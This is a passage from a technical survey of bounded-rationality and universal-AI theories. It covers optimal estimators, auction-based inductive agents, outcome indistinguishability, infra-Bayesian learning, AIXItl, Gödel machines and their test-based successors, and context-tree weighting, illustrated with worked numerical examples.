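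If no rival beats $P$ by more than $\varepsilon$, then $c$ is at most $\sqrt\varepsilon$. Kosoy calls this property orthogonality and also proves the converse, that an estimator with no such correlations is optimal. In ordinary probability theory, the error of a quantity's expected value given some information is likewise uncorrelated with every function of that information. Here, what a fast program can compute from the question takes the place of the information.

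The estimates are therefore approximately calibrated. If a fraction $\alpha$ of the questions receive estimates between 0.7 and 0.8, the share of those questions whose answer is yes lies within $\sqrt{\varepsilon/\alpha}$ of that range. For $\varepsilon=0.0001$, this share is between 68 and 82 percent if the group contains a quarter of all the questions, but the bound weakens to between 60 and 90 percent if it contains one in a hundred.

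Optimal estimates also add up for mutually exclusive events and, under suitable conditions, multiply for independent ones. Kosoy also defines conditional estimates, which are essentially unique even for questions where the condition is false, provided it is hard enough for fast programs to detect that it is false. Logical induction has no comparable guarantee.

The simplest worked case uses a one-way function $g$ that never gives two inputs the same output. A program receives $g(x)$ and $y$, where $x$ and $y$ are random $k$-bit strings, and estimates the probability that $x$ has an odd number of ones in the positions where $y$ has a one. For $x=1011$ and $y=0110$, the number is odd, because the two strings share a one only in the third position. The program's input always determines the answer, yet among fast programs the constant estimate 1/2, with a squared error of 1/4, is optimal. A program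 with an error of 0.24 could guess "odd" with a probability equal to its estimate and be right at least 51 percent of the time. By a standard theorem of cryptography, a fast program this accurate on arbitrarily large inputs could be used to invert $g$.

### When optimal estimators exist

Proving that an estimator is optimal means proving that no fast program does better, which is usually infeasible. Kosoy therefore proves two general existence theorems under a weaker condition, which requires the remaining error to be small only on average over different time limits.

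One theorem covers every problem but allows the estimator an advice string, which can depend on the size of the question and the time limit but not on the question itself. The advice identifies the best program of up to a certain length, so 20 bits can select one of about a million programs. Computing the advice may take enormously long or be impossible. Kosoy suggests thinking of this computation as slow preparation for an estimator that then answers quickly.

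The other theorem applies when a fast program can generate random questions together with unbiased estimates of their answers. It covers the problem involving $g$, because a program that picks $x$ and $y$ can compute both $g(x)$ and the answer. The estimator generates $\ell^4$ examples, tries every program of up to $\ell$ bits on them, and applies the most accurate one to the real question. For $\ell=10$, it tests about 2,000 programs on 10,000 examples. Like Levin search, this method tries all short programs, and it needs no advice if the generator needs none.

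Without advice, some problems have no optimal estimator, and Savage's remote digits can be one of them. Suppose the only question of size $k$ is whether the $10^k$th digit of π is a 7. A program that always answers 1 has no error if the digit is a 7, and otherwise a program that always answers 0 has none. For every large $k$, an optimal estimator would have to come close to whichever program is right, which amounts to computing the digit. If no fast program can do that, no optimal estimator exists. The estimate 0.1 could be optimal if there were many questions of each size, drawn from many positions in π.

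### Hypotheses that bid for decisions

In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) consider an agent that has to act as well as form beliefs. It faces a long series of decisions. Each time, it chooses an option, estimates the reward it will receive, and then observes only the reward of the option it chose. Rewards lie between 0 and 1.

A hypothesis is a program that recommends an option and promises a reward. The agent is a boundedly rational inductive agent for a given set of hypotheses if it meets two conditions:

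- In the long run, its estimates do not exceed its rewards on average.
- If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate infinitely often, the agent has reason to reject it. The agent must test the hypothesis by following its recommendations infinitely often, and in those tests the total reward must fall further and further below the total promised.

Suppose decision $t$ offers either a sure payment of $x_t$ or a ticket that pays the $2^t$th binary digit of π. One hypothesis recommends the sure payment and promises exactly $x_t$. It never overpromises, so the agent's estimate must eventually be at least $x_t$. Other hypotheses recommend the ticket and promise amounts just below 0.5, such as 0.49 or 0.499. If the agent cannot predict the digits better than chance, the ticket pays 0.5 on average, so the agent cannot keep rejecting these hypotheses either. Since the agent must also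 earn what it estimates, it has to average at least the larger of $x_t$ and 0.5. It can do so only by choosing the ticket in nearly all cases where $x_t$ is below 0.5 and the payment in nearly all cases where it is above.

An auction produces such an agent. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, or its entire wealth if that is less. The highest bidder chooses the option, pays its bid and receives the reward, and its bid becomes the agent's estimate of that reward. Suppose a hypothesis with a wealth of 1 promises 0.9 from an option that always pays 0.6. It bids 0.9, receives 0.6 and is left with 0.7. It then bids 0.7 and is left with 0.6. From then on, it cannot bid more than the option pays.

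Every hypothesis also receives a small allowance in each round, so that one with a bad start can try again. In round $t$, the $i$th hypothesis might receive $1/(t\,i^2)$. Each hypothesis receives an unlimited amount over time, but the total allowance per round shrinks to zero. The agent's total overestimate cannot exceed the sum of all allowances so far, which is about 24 after a million rounds, or an average of 0.000024 per round.

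The auction takes much less computation than the known algorithm for logical induction. If the hypotheses take on the order of $g(t)$ steps in round $t$, the auction takes $g(t)$ times a factor that can grow as slowly as desired, though the slower it grows, the longer new hypotheses must wait before they can bid. A version of Putnam's argument shows that some extra time is unavoidable. If the agent ran within the same limit as its hypotheses, one of them could compute the agent's choice, recommend a different option and promise a reward of 1, and the agent would never test it.

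Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if some fast program can always identify an option with a guaranteed payoff, the agent's average reward is eventually at least the average guarantee. They prove the same for an option whose payoffs look random to the agent but have known averages.

These guarantees also cover decisions that refer to the agent itself. Suppose one option pays 0.5, while the other pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option here and 0 otherwise. A logically omniscient agent that picks the better option faces a contradiction, because it knows which option it will choose, and the other option always pays more. A boundedly rational inductive agent learns to take the 0.5 almost every time.

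By design, the theory does not compare rewards with what other options would have given. Let $p$ be the probability that the agent chooses option A, and suppose A gives a reward of $\tfrac14+\tfrac p2$ and B gives $\tfrac p4$ more than A. An agent that always chooses A gets 0.75, when B would have given 1. An agent that always chooses B gets only 0.25, but A would have given no more, so minimising regret leads to the lower reward. Decision theorists disagree about such problems.

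The criterion does not require an agent's estimates to be coherent, and it concerns only the reward of the current decision. It also only loosely constrains the outcome when two such agents play a game. They can learn to cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, but they can also settle close to any other outcome that gives each player more than it could guarantee for itself.

### Predictions that pass every test in a class

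A patient either survives the next five years or does not, so nobody can observe whether that patient's chance of survival was 70 percent. In *Outcome Indistinguishability* (2020), Dwork, Kim and colleagues instead ask whether a bounded observer can tell real outcomes from outcomes simulated with the predicted probabilities.

A test $A$ reads the description of an individual $i$ and an outcome, and answers 0 or 1. The outcome is either the real one, $o_i^*$, or a simulated one, $\tilde o_i$, which is 1 with the predicted probability $\tilde p_i$. The predictor is outcome indistinguishable for a class of tests if every test in the class satisfies

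$$\bigl|\Pr[A(i,o_i^*)=1]-\Pr[A(i,\tilde o_i)=1]\bigr|\;\le\;\varepsilon.$$

Suppose a predictor gives every patient a 50 percent chance of survival, but a fifth of the patients are over 70 and 30 percent of those survive. A test that outputs 1 for survivors over 70 does so for 6 percent of the real cases and 10 percent of the simulated ones. The predictor fails this test for any $\varepsilon$ below 0.04.

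If $p_i^*$ is the true probability, which may be 0 or 1, the gap between the two rates is the absolute value of

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(p_i^*-\tilde p_i)\,(A(i,1)-A(i,0))\bigr].$$

This is the correlation in Kosoy's orthogonality condition, with the difference between the test's two answers in place of $S$. The designer can also use it to repair the predictor. If the gap for some test is above $\varepsilon$, shifting each prediction by $\varepsilon$ times that difference, in the direction that narrows the gap, lowers the expected squared distance from the true probabilities by at least $\varepsilon^2$. If the first predictor gives everyone 1/2, this distance is at most 1/4 at first, so $\varepsilon=0.1$ requires at most 25 repairs. Dwork and colleagues use an argument of this kind to build their predictors. The designer can estimate the gaps from observed outcomes, without knowing the true probabilities.

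How large the predictor must be depends on what the tests can examine. The table gives sufficient sizes, up to constants, for tests that are circuits with $s$ gates. In the last row, the size of the tests may be any fixed polynomial in the length of the predictor's code and in $d$, the number of bits in each individual's description.

| What the test can examine | Size of the predictor |
|---|---|
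| The individual and the outcome | $s/\varepsilon^2$ |
| Also the prediction for that individual | $s/\varepsilon^2$ |
| Also predictions for up to $q$ other individuals | $s\cdot q^{O(1/\varepsilon^2)}$ |
| The predictor's code | $d^{\,2^{O(1/\varepsilon^2)}}$ |

None of these sizes depends on how complicated the real process is. Tests that use the individual's prediction essentially check calibration within many groups at once, so that, for example, about 70 percent of the smokers with a prediction of 0.7 should survive. The predictor's size grows much faster if tests can also query it about other individuals, because each repair adds a test that may contain $q$ copies of the current predictor when it makes $q$ queries. With ten queries and 25 repairs, there could be $10^{25}$ copies.

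Much of this growth is probably unavoidable. Dwork and colleagues construct a series of increasingly hard problems in which a test can check the predictor's answer to one problem by asking it about easier ones. A predictor that passes all the tests must solve even the hardest problem, although each test is fast. The proof assumes that counting groups of $k$ mutually connected points in a network takes time that grows like the network's size raised to a power proportional to $k$. Dwork and colleagues conclude that anyone auditing a risk-prediction algorithm needs to be able to query it, since a record of past predictions allows only weaker tests.

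A predictor that passes every test can still be far from the true probabilities. If each person's outcome is already determined but no test can distinguish the outcomes from fair coin flips, a predictor that assigns 1/2 to everyone passes, even though each true probability is 0 or 1.

### Sets of distributions for incomplete hypotheses

Bayesian learning works best if one of the hypotheses is true or nearly true. A bounded agent often can't have such a hypothesis when its environment contains other agents as complex as itself. Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, allows hypotheses that describe the environment only partly. A hypothesis is roughly a set of probability distributions, and the agent chooses the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward over that set.

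*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two slot machines. The agent knows only that the first machine pays 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, that the second pays 1 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, and that these probabilities may change at every step. An infra-Bayesian agent always plays the second machine, which guarantees an average of at least 0.4. It would not switch even if the first machine kept paying more, because an adversary could be setting the odds. A Bayesian agent has to choose a prior first. With a uniform prior it would also play the second machine, but other priors would favour the first.

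Updating requires care because an observation can change which distribution is the worst case. Suppose an observation has probability 0.6 under distribution A and 0.9 under distribution B. The agent's plan is worth 1 if the observation does not occur. If it does occur, the plan is worth 0.5 under A and 0.6 under B. Before the observation, the plan is worth $0.6\times0.5+0.4=0.70$ under A and $0.9\times0.6+0.1=0.64$ under B, so B is the worst case. If the agent compared only 0.5 with 0.6 after the observation, A would become the worst case and the agent might abandon its plan. The infra-Bayesian update therefore keeps the weights 0.6 and 0.9 and the added terms 0.4 and 0.1, so that later choices agree with the original plan.

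Aryal and colleagues tested a small implementation on two machines with winning probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7. In risky worlds, the better machine also had a small chance of a loss of 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent did not assign a probability to the world being risky. The table shows results for agents that always chose the option with the highest estimated value.

| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Median regret | Runs with a catastrophic loss |
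|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 99% | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 609.6 | 65% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 0.4 | 1.5% |

The infra-Bayesian agent did much better than another agent only when the other agent's prior was badly wrong. In mostly safe worlds, its caution made its median regret about a hundred times that of the Bayesian agent.

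Planning for the worst case does not by itself reduce computation, but Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, found a class of problems that have an efficient learner. In these problems, an adversary secretly picks a hypothesis at the start. In each round, the learner chooses an action, and the adversary chooses any distribution of outcomes that the hypothesis allows. The benchmark is the highest reward per round that the learner could guarantee if it knew the hypothesis but not the adversary's choices.

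In the tractable case, actions and outcomes are points in two balls, rewards are linear, and each hypothesis is a set of linear equations that the action and the average outcome must satisfy. The learner keeps an ellipsoid of the combinations it has learned are possible. It picks the action with the best worst-case score, using a penalty term to make outcomes outside the ellipsoid count less. It repeats that action until the average outcome is too far outside the ellipsoid, then enlarges the ellipsoid and chooses again.

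After $T$ rounds, it has enlarged the ellipsoid only about $\log T$ times. If $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty, each of these periods costs about $\lambda$ and each round costs about another $1/\lambda$, so the total regret is roughly

$$\lambda\log T+\frac T\lambda.$$

With $\lambda=\sqrt T$, this is about $\sqrt T$ apart from logarithmic and problem-dependent factors, or about 1,000 for a million rounds. No learner can improve on this growth rate by more than logarithmic factors. Kosoy and Pathak first proved a bound of $T^{2/3}$, or about 10,000 for a million rounds, and the language model GPT-6 Astra then improved it to $\sqrt T$.

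Small changes make the problem NP-hard. Replacing the ball of outcomes with a simplex, the higher-dimensional version of a triangle, makes finding the best action hard even for a learner that knows the true hypothesis. In another example, learning is hard even though finding the best action is easy. According to Kosoy and Pathak, Appel and Kosoy proved regret bounds in 2025 for a broader setting that includes some reinforcement learning, but did not address computing time.

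### Comparing the four standards

| Standard | What is bounded | Guarantee | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal estimators | The estimator and its rivals, to polynomial time | Nearly the lowest average squared error | May need advice, or may not exist |
| Bounded inductive rationality | The hypotheses, to a chosen time limit | Long-run reward at least as high as hypotheses can reliably promise | Slightly more time than the hypotheses, and no deadline |
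| Outcome indistinguishability | The tests, to a chosen size | Real and simulated outcomes pass each test at nearly the same rate | A predictor larger than the tests, sometimes vastly so |
| Infra-Bayesianism | How much each hypothesis specifies | Reward close to the best guaranteed level, for learnable classes | Missed gains in safe worlds, and hard computations outside special cases |

The standards deal with Putnam's argument in different ways. The auction runs for longer than its hypotheses, and Dwork's predictors can be larger than the tests. An optimal estimator can run at the same speed as the estimators it is compared with, because the questions are fixed before anyone chooses the estimator, so nobody can design them to make it fail. Robust bandits include an adversary, but the learner only has to match what it could have guaranteed against that adversary.

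These standards value the gambler's ticket differently. An auction agent that faces many such bets on decimal digits learns to value a ticket at about 0.1 if it cannot predict the digits. If an infra-Bayesian agent considers every digit possible but assigns the digits no probabilities, it values the ticket at zero, the guaranteed payoff. Although infra-Bayesianism does not put probabilities on unfinished computations, Wyeth considers it more promising than approaches that do, because its researchers look for algorithms with provable guarantees.

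The auction could also help with Savage's original problem of whether to compute the digit before betting. If computing first is one of the options, and the reward is reduced by a penalty for the computation, the agent can learn from a long series of similar bets whether computing first earns more reward.

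## Agents that search for proofs: AIXItl and the Gödel machine

In the auction that Oesterheld and colleagues designed, a hypothesis that overestimates reward loses its wealth. AIXItl, Hutter's computable version of AIXI, guards against overestimates in advance by following a program only if it has found a proof that the program never overstates its expected reward. The Gödel machine, which Schmidhuber proposed three years later, also uses proofs, but to decide when to rewrite its own code.

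### From limited environments to limited policies

Hutter rejected the obvious way to make AIXI computable, which is to keep its formula but admit only environment programs of at most $l$ bits that run for at most $t$ steps. The agent would still have to search AIXI's whole tree of possible futures, running up to $2^l$ programs for $t$ steps each at the end of every branch. The resulting performance guarantee would hold only against agents that also search the whole tree. In chess, the agent would outperform a player that spends $t$ steps examining every line of play, but such a player is very weak.

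AIXItl puts the limits on policies instead. Each candidate is a program of at most $l$ bits that chooses an action within $t$ steps and can use any planning method. AIXItl runs all the candidates and follows the best one. Hutter's *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* compares running every program to monkeys at typewriters, one of which eventually writes Shakespeare; the difficult part is recognising the best output.

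### Why ratings need proofs

The ideal measure of a policy $p$ after a history $h$ is its expected future reward under AIXI's universal weights,

$$V^p(h)=\sum_{q}2^{-\ell(q)}\,R(p,q,h),$$

where $q$ ranges over all environment programs that fit the history, and $R(p,q,h)$ is the total reward that $p$ would go on to collect from $q$. No program can compute this sum. Hutter therefore has every candidate print a number along with its action. This number, its rating, serves as an estimate of $V^p(h)$, and AIXItl performs the action with the highest rating.

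This rule would fail without a further condition. Some short program prints an arbitrary action and the largest number it can write in $t$ steps, and AIXItl would follow that program in every cycle. Capping the ratings at the highest possible reward would not help, because for every action there is a program that prints that action with the cap as its rating.

Hutter therefore admits only programs whose rating never exceeds $V^p(h)$, in any cycle and after any history, and calls them valid approximations. A candidate can meet this condition by counting only the environments it has found so far. Suppose AIXI has one cycle left, two buttons to choose from, and two environment programs to consider, of 3 and 5 bits. The left button gives a reward of 0.4 under both programs, and the right button gives a reward of 1 under the 5-bit program only. A candidate that has found only the 5-bit program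 presses right and prints the rating $1/32$, or about 0.03. A candidate that has found both programs presses left and prints $0.4\times(1/8+1/32)$, or about 0.06. Both ratings are valid, so AIXItl follows the higher one and presses left.

This method requires rewards that are never negative. Otherwise, an environment program that the candidate has not yet found could lower the true value below the rating. Hutter also leaves out the usual division by the total weight of all environment programs that fit the history. Omitting it does not change which policy is best, and it allows improving lower bounds to approach the highest achievable value.

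### The algorithm and its optimality theorem

AIXItl has a third limit, the maximum proof length $L$. It works as follows:

1. Before the first cycle, it generates every string of $L$ bits and checks whether the string encodes a proof that some program is a valid approximation. It keeps the programs for which it finds a proof.
2. It discards those longer than $l$ bits.
3. In each cycle, it gives every remaining program the actual history and runs it for up to $t$ steps. If the program does not finish, its rating for that cycle is 0.
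4. It performs the action with the highest rating, receives the next percept and starts the next cycle. The programs keep their working memory, so they can reuse earlier calculations.

Hutter calls one program effectively at least as intelligent as another if its rating is at least as high in every cycle and after every history. This is only a partial order, since one program may have the higher rating after some histories and the other program after others. The theorem is that AIXItl is effectively at least as intelligent as every program of at most $l$ bits and $t$ steps per cycle whose validity has a proof of at most $L$ bits. This follows immediately because AIXItl adopts the highest of those programs' ratings.

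| | Order of magnitude | With $l=100$, $t=10^9$, $L=1{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|
| One-off proof search | $L^2\cdot2^L$ steps | $10^{307}$ steps |
| Each cycle | $2^l\cdot t$ steps | $10^{39}$ steps |
| Length of AIXItl's own program | $\log(l\,t\,L)$ bits | a fixed part plus about 50 bits |

A hundred bits is about twelve characters of text and allows about $10^{30}$ programs. A computer that could run $10^{18}$ of them per second would need around 40,000 years to choose one action. The proof search takes far more time, as long as $10^{268}$ cycles in this example, because a proof about a program has to include the program and is usually much longer.

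Hutter (2000) noted in *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence* that Levin search has the same factor of $2^l$ but has still solved some practical problems, so AIXItl might work in toy environments. He expected the factor to be very hard to remove without giving up universality. His fastest algorithm for well-defined problems, which grew out of this work, removes such a factor only by adding an even larger constant.

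### Good programs that AIXItl ignores

A program can act well without being able to justify a lower bound on its expected reward. A strong chess program, for example, may choose its moves by recognising patterns, without calculating anything that would support such a bound. The only rating it can safely give itself is then 0, so AIXItl ignores it. Hutter doubts that, beyond a certain complexity, finding good actions can be completely separate from justifying them, but he concedes that the justification might not translate into a useful bound on $V^p$. AIXItl also ignores programs whose ratings are valid but can't be proved valid in $L$ bits or fewer.

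The gambler's problem shows a drawback of this caution. Suppose only one environment program remains plausible given the history, and it offers either a sure reward of 0.05 or a ticket that pays 1 if the $10^{100}$th decimal digit of π is a 7. To someone who has not computed the digit, the ticket is worth about 0.1. But a candidate program can include the payout in its rating only if it can compute the digit in time or if a short proof settles it. Otherwise AIXItl takes the 0.05, however many such offers it faces, whereas an auction agent would learn to choose the tickets. AIXItl is not logically omniscient, but it gives no value to what it has not proved instead of assigning it a probability.

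The theorem also compares ratings, not rewards, and the two can differ when AIXItl switches programs. Suppose program A begins a two-step plan worth 0.9 and prints a rating of 0.9 (ignoring the environment's weight). In the next cycle, A prints the correct second step but has no time to calculate a bound, so it prints a rating of 0. Program B recommends an action worth 0.1 and prints a rating of 0.1. AIXItl switches to B and earns 0.1, although A would have earned 0.9. Hutter raises the related problem that a program must be able to continue a strategy that another program started. For example, a chess player can easily replace another between games, but would find it hard to do so halfway through one.

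Because $V^p$ is uncomputable, nobody can tell in general how far a rating lies below it, although arbitrarily good lower bounds exist. In 2000 Hutter stated that AIXItl converges to AIXI's behaviour as its limits grow, but in 2003 he wrote only that he expected this "in some sense". Ties between actions are one obstacle to convergence.

### Katayama's unlimited variants

In *Computable Variants of AIXI which are More Powerful than AIXItl*, Katayama (2018) removes the uncomputable parts of AIXI's formula without limiting the length of environment programs. He writes these programs in a language in which every program finishes, such as a typed lambda calculus. Such languages can simulate a Turing machine with any chosen time limit.

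There are still infinitely many environment programs, but their weights have a finite total, so the agent can stop examining programs once the rest cannot change its decision. Suppose one cycle is left, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the programs examined so far have 90 percent of the weight. If they contribute 0.5 to the value of pressing left and 0.3 to the value of pressing right, the remaining 10 percent can raise the value of pressing right to at most 0.4, so the agent can press left without examining any more programs.

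Katayama proves that the value of every action is computable to any desired precision. To avoid exact ties between actions, Katayama changes each program's weight by a random amount on the order of one part in $2^{64}$. Ties then have probability zero, so the agent, called UCAI, can compute its choice with probability 1. If it has to act by a deadline, it can pick at random among the best actions whose values it cannot yet tell apart.

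The claim that UCAI is more powerful than AIXItl relies on Katayama's description of AIXItl as an agent that limits the length and running time of environment programs. Hutter rejected that design, and the AIXItl in his theorem applies the limits to policies instead. UCAI covers more environments than the rejected design, but this does not show that it outperforms the AIXItl in the theorem.

A language in which every program finishes also cannot express every computable environment, by Putnam's diagonal argument. Katayama considers this restriction harmless, since an environment need only finish its reply within each cycle. It can still carry out an endless computation over many cycles by storing the state of a Turing machine's tape between them. The greater difficulty is that UCAI must simulate environments many times in every cycle, with no fixed limit on how long this takes. *Approaches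 to Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) concludes that computation time remains as much a problem for UCAI as for AIXItl.

### The Gödel machine

AIXItl cannot shorten its own proof search, even when the search is obviously a waste of time. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) removes this restriction by making all the software open to change, including the proof search.

The Gödel machine starts with two programs that share its time. One interacts with the environment and can be any existing method, even AIXItl. The other searches for proofs from a set of axioms that describe the hardware, the machine's initial software, what its designers know about the environment, and the utility function it is to maximise. Utility is typically the expected total reward over the machine's remaining lifetime, so time spent on proof search counts against utility whenever it delays or reduces reward.

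The search looks for a new piece of code together with a proof of what Schmidhuber calls a target theorem:

$$u(\text{run the new code at time } t_1)\;>\;u(\text{leave the software as it is at time } t_1).$$

The theorem refers to a time $t_1$ slightly in the future, because checking the proof and switching code take time. If the machine finds such a proof before $t_1$, it runs the new code, which may rewrite anything except a few parts reserved for the hardware.

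Schmidhuber applies Levin search to programs that write proofs, rather than going through proofs in order of length as AIXItl does. If a 50-bit program can write a 1,000-bit proof, this search takes about $2^{52}$ times the program's running time, while AIXItl's method takes about $2^{1000}$ attempts.

### In what sense a rewrite is globally optimal

A program that accepts every improvement it finds can get stuck with a mediocre one. Schmidhuber proves that the Gödel machine avoids this, because it rewrites its software only after proving that the rewrite is better than keeping the current version and continuing to search, which might find a better rewrite later.

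Suppose the machine has 100 hours left and earns 1 unit of reward per hour. It finds a rewrite that would raise this to 2 units per hour but delete the proof searcher, for a total of 200. If it waited, it would find a rewrite after ten hours that earns 4 units per hour, for a total of $10+4\times90=370$. The target theorem for the first rewrite is therefore false, and a machine with true axioms cannot prove it. A version of the first rewrite that kept the searcher would earn $2\times10+4\times90=380$, so its target theorem is true, and the machine will switch if it finds a proof in time.

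This optimality is relative to the rewrites that the existing searcher would otherwise find, so a much better program may exist that the searcher would never reach. Schmidhuber's theorem assumes only that the axioms are consistent, but they must also be true. Consistent axioms can still describe the environment wrongly, and the machine could then prove that a harmful rewrite is useful and carry it out.

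The machine can change its axioms or its utility function, but only if it can prove that the change is better according to its current utility function. It therefore can't switch to a new utility function just because that function assigns enormous rewards. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) extends the optimality guarantee to another self-improving design, in which the axioms and the utility function are read-only.

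### Can the machine prove enough?

By Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, some true statements can't be proved from the machine's axioms, and these may include statements that a rewrite is useful. Schmidhuber accepts that the machine will miss such rewrites, but replies that people can't do much without a proof either. This reply is weak, because people often adopt a change that worked in a trial without proving that it will keep working.

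Schmidhuber argues that Rice's theorem does not limit the Gödel machine to proving trivial improvements. The theorem says that no program can decide any nontrivial property of what arbitrary programs compute. His reason is that it concerns functions with infinitely many possible inputs, while the machine will face a limited number of events in its lifetime. The theorem also rules out only a general method for all programs, so it may still be possible to prove such properties of particular programs.

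Some useful rewrites have easy proofs. If the machine starts out running AIXItl in an environment that rewards pressing a lever, a short proof may show that it should abandon AIXItl's enormous proof search and start pressing. The machine also doesn't have to calculate the utilities, as long as it can show which is higher. For instance, it may be clear that doubling the speed of a subroutine is worth the short time the rewrite takes.

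Rewrites with less predictable effects are harder to justify. To prove that making one now is better than waiting, the machine must rule out that the searcher would soon find a better one. If the new code keeps the searcher, the proof must also account for later rewrites. Schmidhuber argues that a proof of the target theorem automatically covers these, since they affect utility. But the justification for a later rewrite would be a proof from the machine's axioms that it is useful, and a consistent system of this kind cannot prove in general that everything it proves is true. The earlier proof therefore needs a more specific argument, such as a comparison between two versions of the machine that differ only in speed.

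Zhang, Hu and colleagues argue in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) that, without restrictive assumptions, it is impossible in practice to prove that a change to an AI system will be beneficial. For example, a new testing tool meant to help a coding agent may confuse the language model that has to use it. Whether it does depends on how the model was trained, which no convenient set of axioms describes.

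### Replacing proofs with tests

The Darwin Gödel Machine therefore tests its rewrites. It starts with one coding agent, a program built around a fixed language model. In each round, it picks an agent from an archive, favouring agents with high scores and few descendants. That agent studies the logs of its test results, proposes a change to its own code and makes it. The new version takes a set of programming tests and enters the archive if it can still edit code.

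After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 percent of the tasks on a subset of SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, compared with 20 percent for the first agent. On the programming benchmark Polyglot, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. When Zhang and colleagues had the original agent make all the changes, progress soon levelled off. The archive also mattered, because the best agent on SWE-bench had two ancestors that scored lower than their own parents, and a rule of keeping only immediate improvements would have eliminated them.

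A test score measures how well an agent performs now, while the target theorem also covers what the agent will later become. To connect the two, the Darwin Gödel Machine assumes that an agent that does better on programming tests is also better at improving its own code. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, from later in 2025, instead judges an agent by the combined results of all its descendants. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) reports that the Huxley-Gödel Machine's designers prove that, under certain assumptions, knowing the true value of this measure would be enough to simulate a Gödel machine. In practice, the system has to estimate that value from the descendants produced so far.

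The Darwin Gödel Machine also relies on a fixed procedure for telling an agent what to improve. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) makes this procedure part of the code that the agent can edit. The new system performed similarly to the original on Polyglot. In predicting which research papers a conference would accept, its best agents had a median accuracy of 71 percent on new papers, compared with 0 for the original system and 59 percent for a version that people had adapted to the task. The difference between 71 and 59 percent was not statistically significant, and the starting score was 0 because the answers were in the wrong format. Improvements to the procedure also carried over to a new task, grading solutions to mathematical olympiad problems.

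The language model and the tests stayed fixed in these experiments, as did the rule for choosing parents in the main ones. Zhang and colleagues state that their results do not establish unlimited or self-accelerating improvement. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) identifies a limit on both the Gödel machine and its test-based successors. If the outside resources are fixed, a single unchanging program with access to them can simulate the entire self-improvement process. Rewriting its own code can make an agent faster or more successful, but cannot let it solve a problem that no program with the same resources could solve.

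## Agents with limited memory and planning time

AIXItl and the Gödel machine use most of their running time to search a huge range of programs. An agent can avoid that search by using a much smaller set of hypotheses, chosen so that averaging over all of them is fast. Context-tree weighting does this for prediction. Combining it with a sampling method for planning led to the first substantial implementation of an agent based on AIXI.

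### Context-tree weighting

*The Context-Tree Weighting Method* (Willems, Shtarkov and Tjalkens, 1995) studies sequences in which the next bit depends only on the last few. In one example, the next bit is a 1 with probability 0.1 if the last bit was a 1. If the last two bits were 10, the probability is 0.3, and if they were 00, it is 0.5. A context tree represents these rules. Its root splits on the most recent bit, and the next level splits on the bit before that. Each leaf stores the probability that the next bit is a 1. Branches can differ in depth, and in this example only the branch for a 0 splits again.

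The predictor is not given the right tree or the biases, so it averages over all trees up to some maximum depth $D$. There are 5 trees of depth at most 2, 26 of depth at most 3, and about $10^{181}$ of depth at most 10. A tree $S$ has prior weight $2^{-\Gamma(S)}$, where $\Gamma(S)$ is the number of nodes in $S$, not counting leaves at depth $D$. With $D=3$, the tree in the example has five nodes, so its weight is 1/32. Larger trees get less weight, as longer programs do in $M$.

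For the unknown biases, the method uses an estimate due to Krichevsky and Trofimov. If $a$ ones and $b$ zeros have followed a context so far, the probability of another 1 is

$$\frac{a+\frac12}{a+b+1}.$$

A coin that has only ever shown ones therefore gets the estimates 1/2, 3/4, 5/6, 7/8 and so on.

The algorithm stores these counts for every context $s$ of up to $D$ bits. Let $P_e(s)$ be the probability that the estimate gives, bit by bit, to everything that has followed $s$. The algorithm then combines the contexts from the longest to the shortest:

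$$P_w(s)=\begin{cases}P_e(s)&\text{if } s \text{ has } D \text{ bits}\\[3pt]\tfrac12P_e(s)+\tfrac12\,P_w(0s)\,P_w(1s)&\text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $0s$ and $1s$ are the two contexts that reach one bit further back. The term $P_e(s)$ covers the trees that stop at $s$, and the product covers those that split there. After a split, the two subtrees can take any form independently, so multiplying the total for one side by the total for the other gives the sum over all pairs. If each side has 26 possible subtrees, one multiplication takes care of 676 pairs. The value at the root is the exact average over all trees. A new bit changes the counts only for the contexts that precede it, so each update involves $D+1$ nodes.

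With $D=1$ there are two trees, each with weight 1/2. One uses a single coin for every bit, and the other has separate coins for the bits after a 0 and the bits after a 1. Suppose the data are 101010, the sequence that Laplace's rule failed to predict, and the bit before them was a 0. Each bit then differs from the one before it, so each of the second tree's coins gives the same result three times and contributes $\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac34\cdot\tfrac56=\tfrac5{16}$.

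| Tree | Probability of 101010 | Share afterwards | Probability that a 1 comes next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single coin | 5/1024 | 1/21 | 1/2 |
| Separate coins | 25/256 | 20/21 | 7/8 |
| Average of both | 105/2048 | | 6/7 |

The average loses 4.3 bits on these six symbols, compared with 7.13 for Laplace's rule and 6 for even odds.

Willems and colleagues prove a regret bound that holds for every sequence. Against a tree $S$ with $|S|$ leaves and any biases, the regret over $n\ge|S|$ bits is at most

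$$\Gamma(S)+|S|\left(\tfrac12\log_2\frac n{|S|}+1\right).$$

The term $\Gamma(S)$ accounts for not knowing the tree, and the rest of the bound for not knowing the biases. The regret against the three-leaf tree above is at most 36 bits over a sequence of a million bits.

### Patterns that context trees miss

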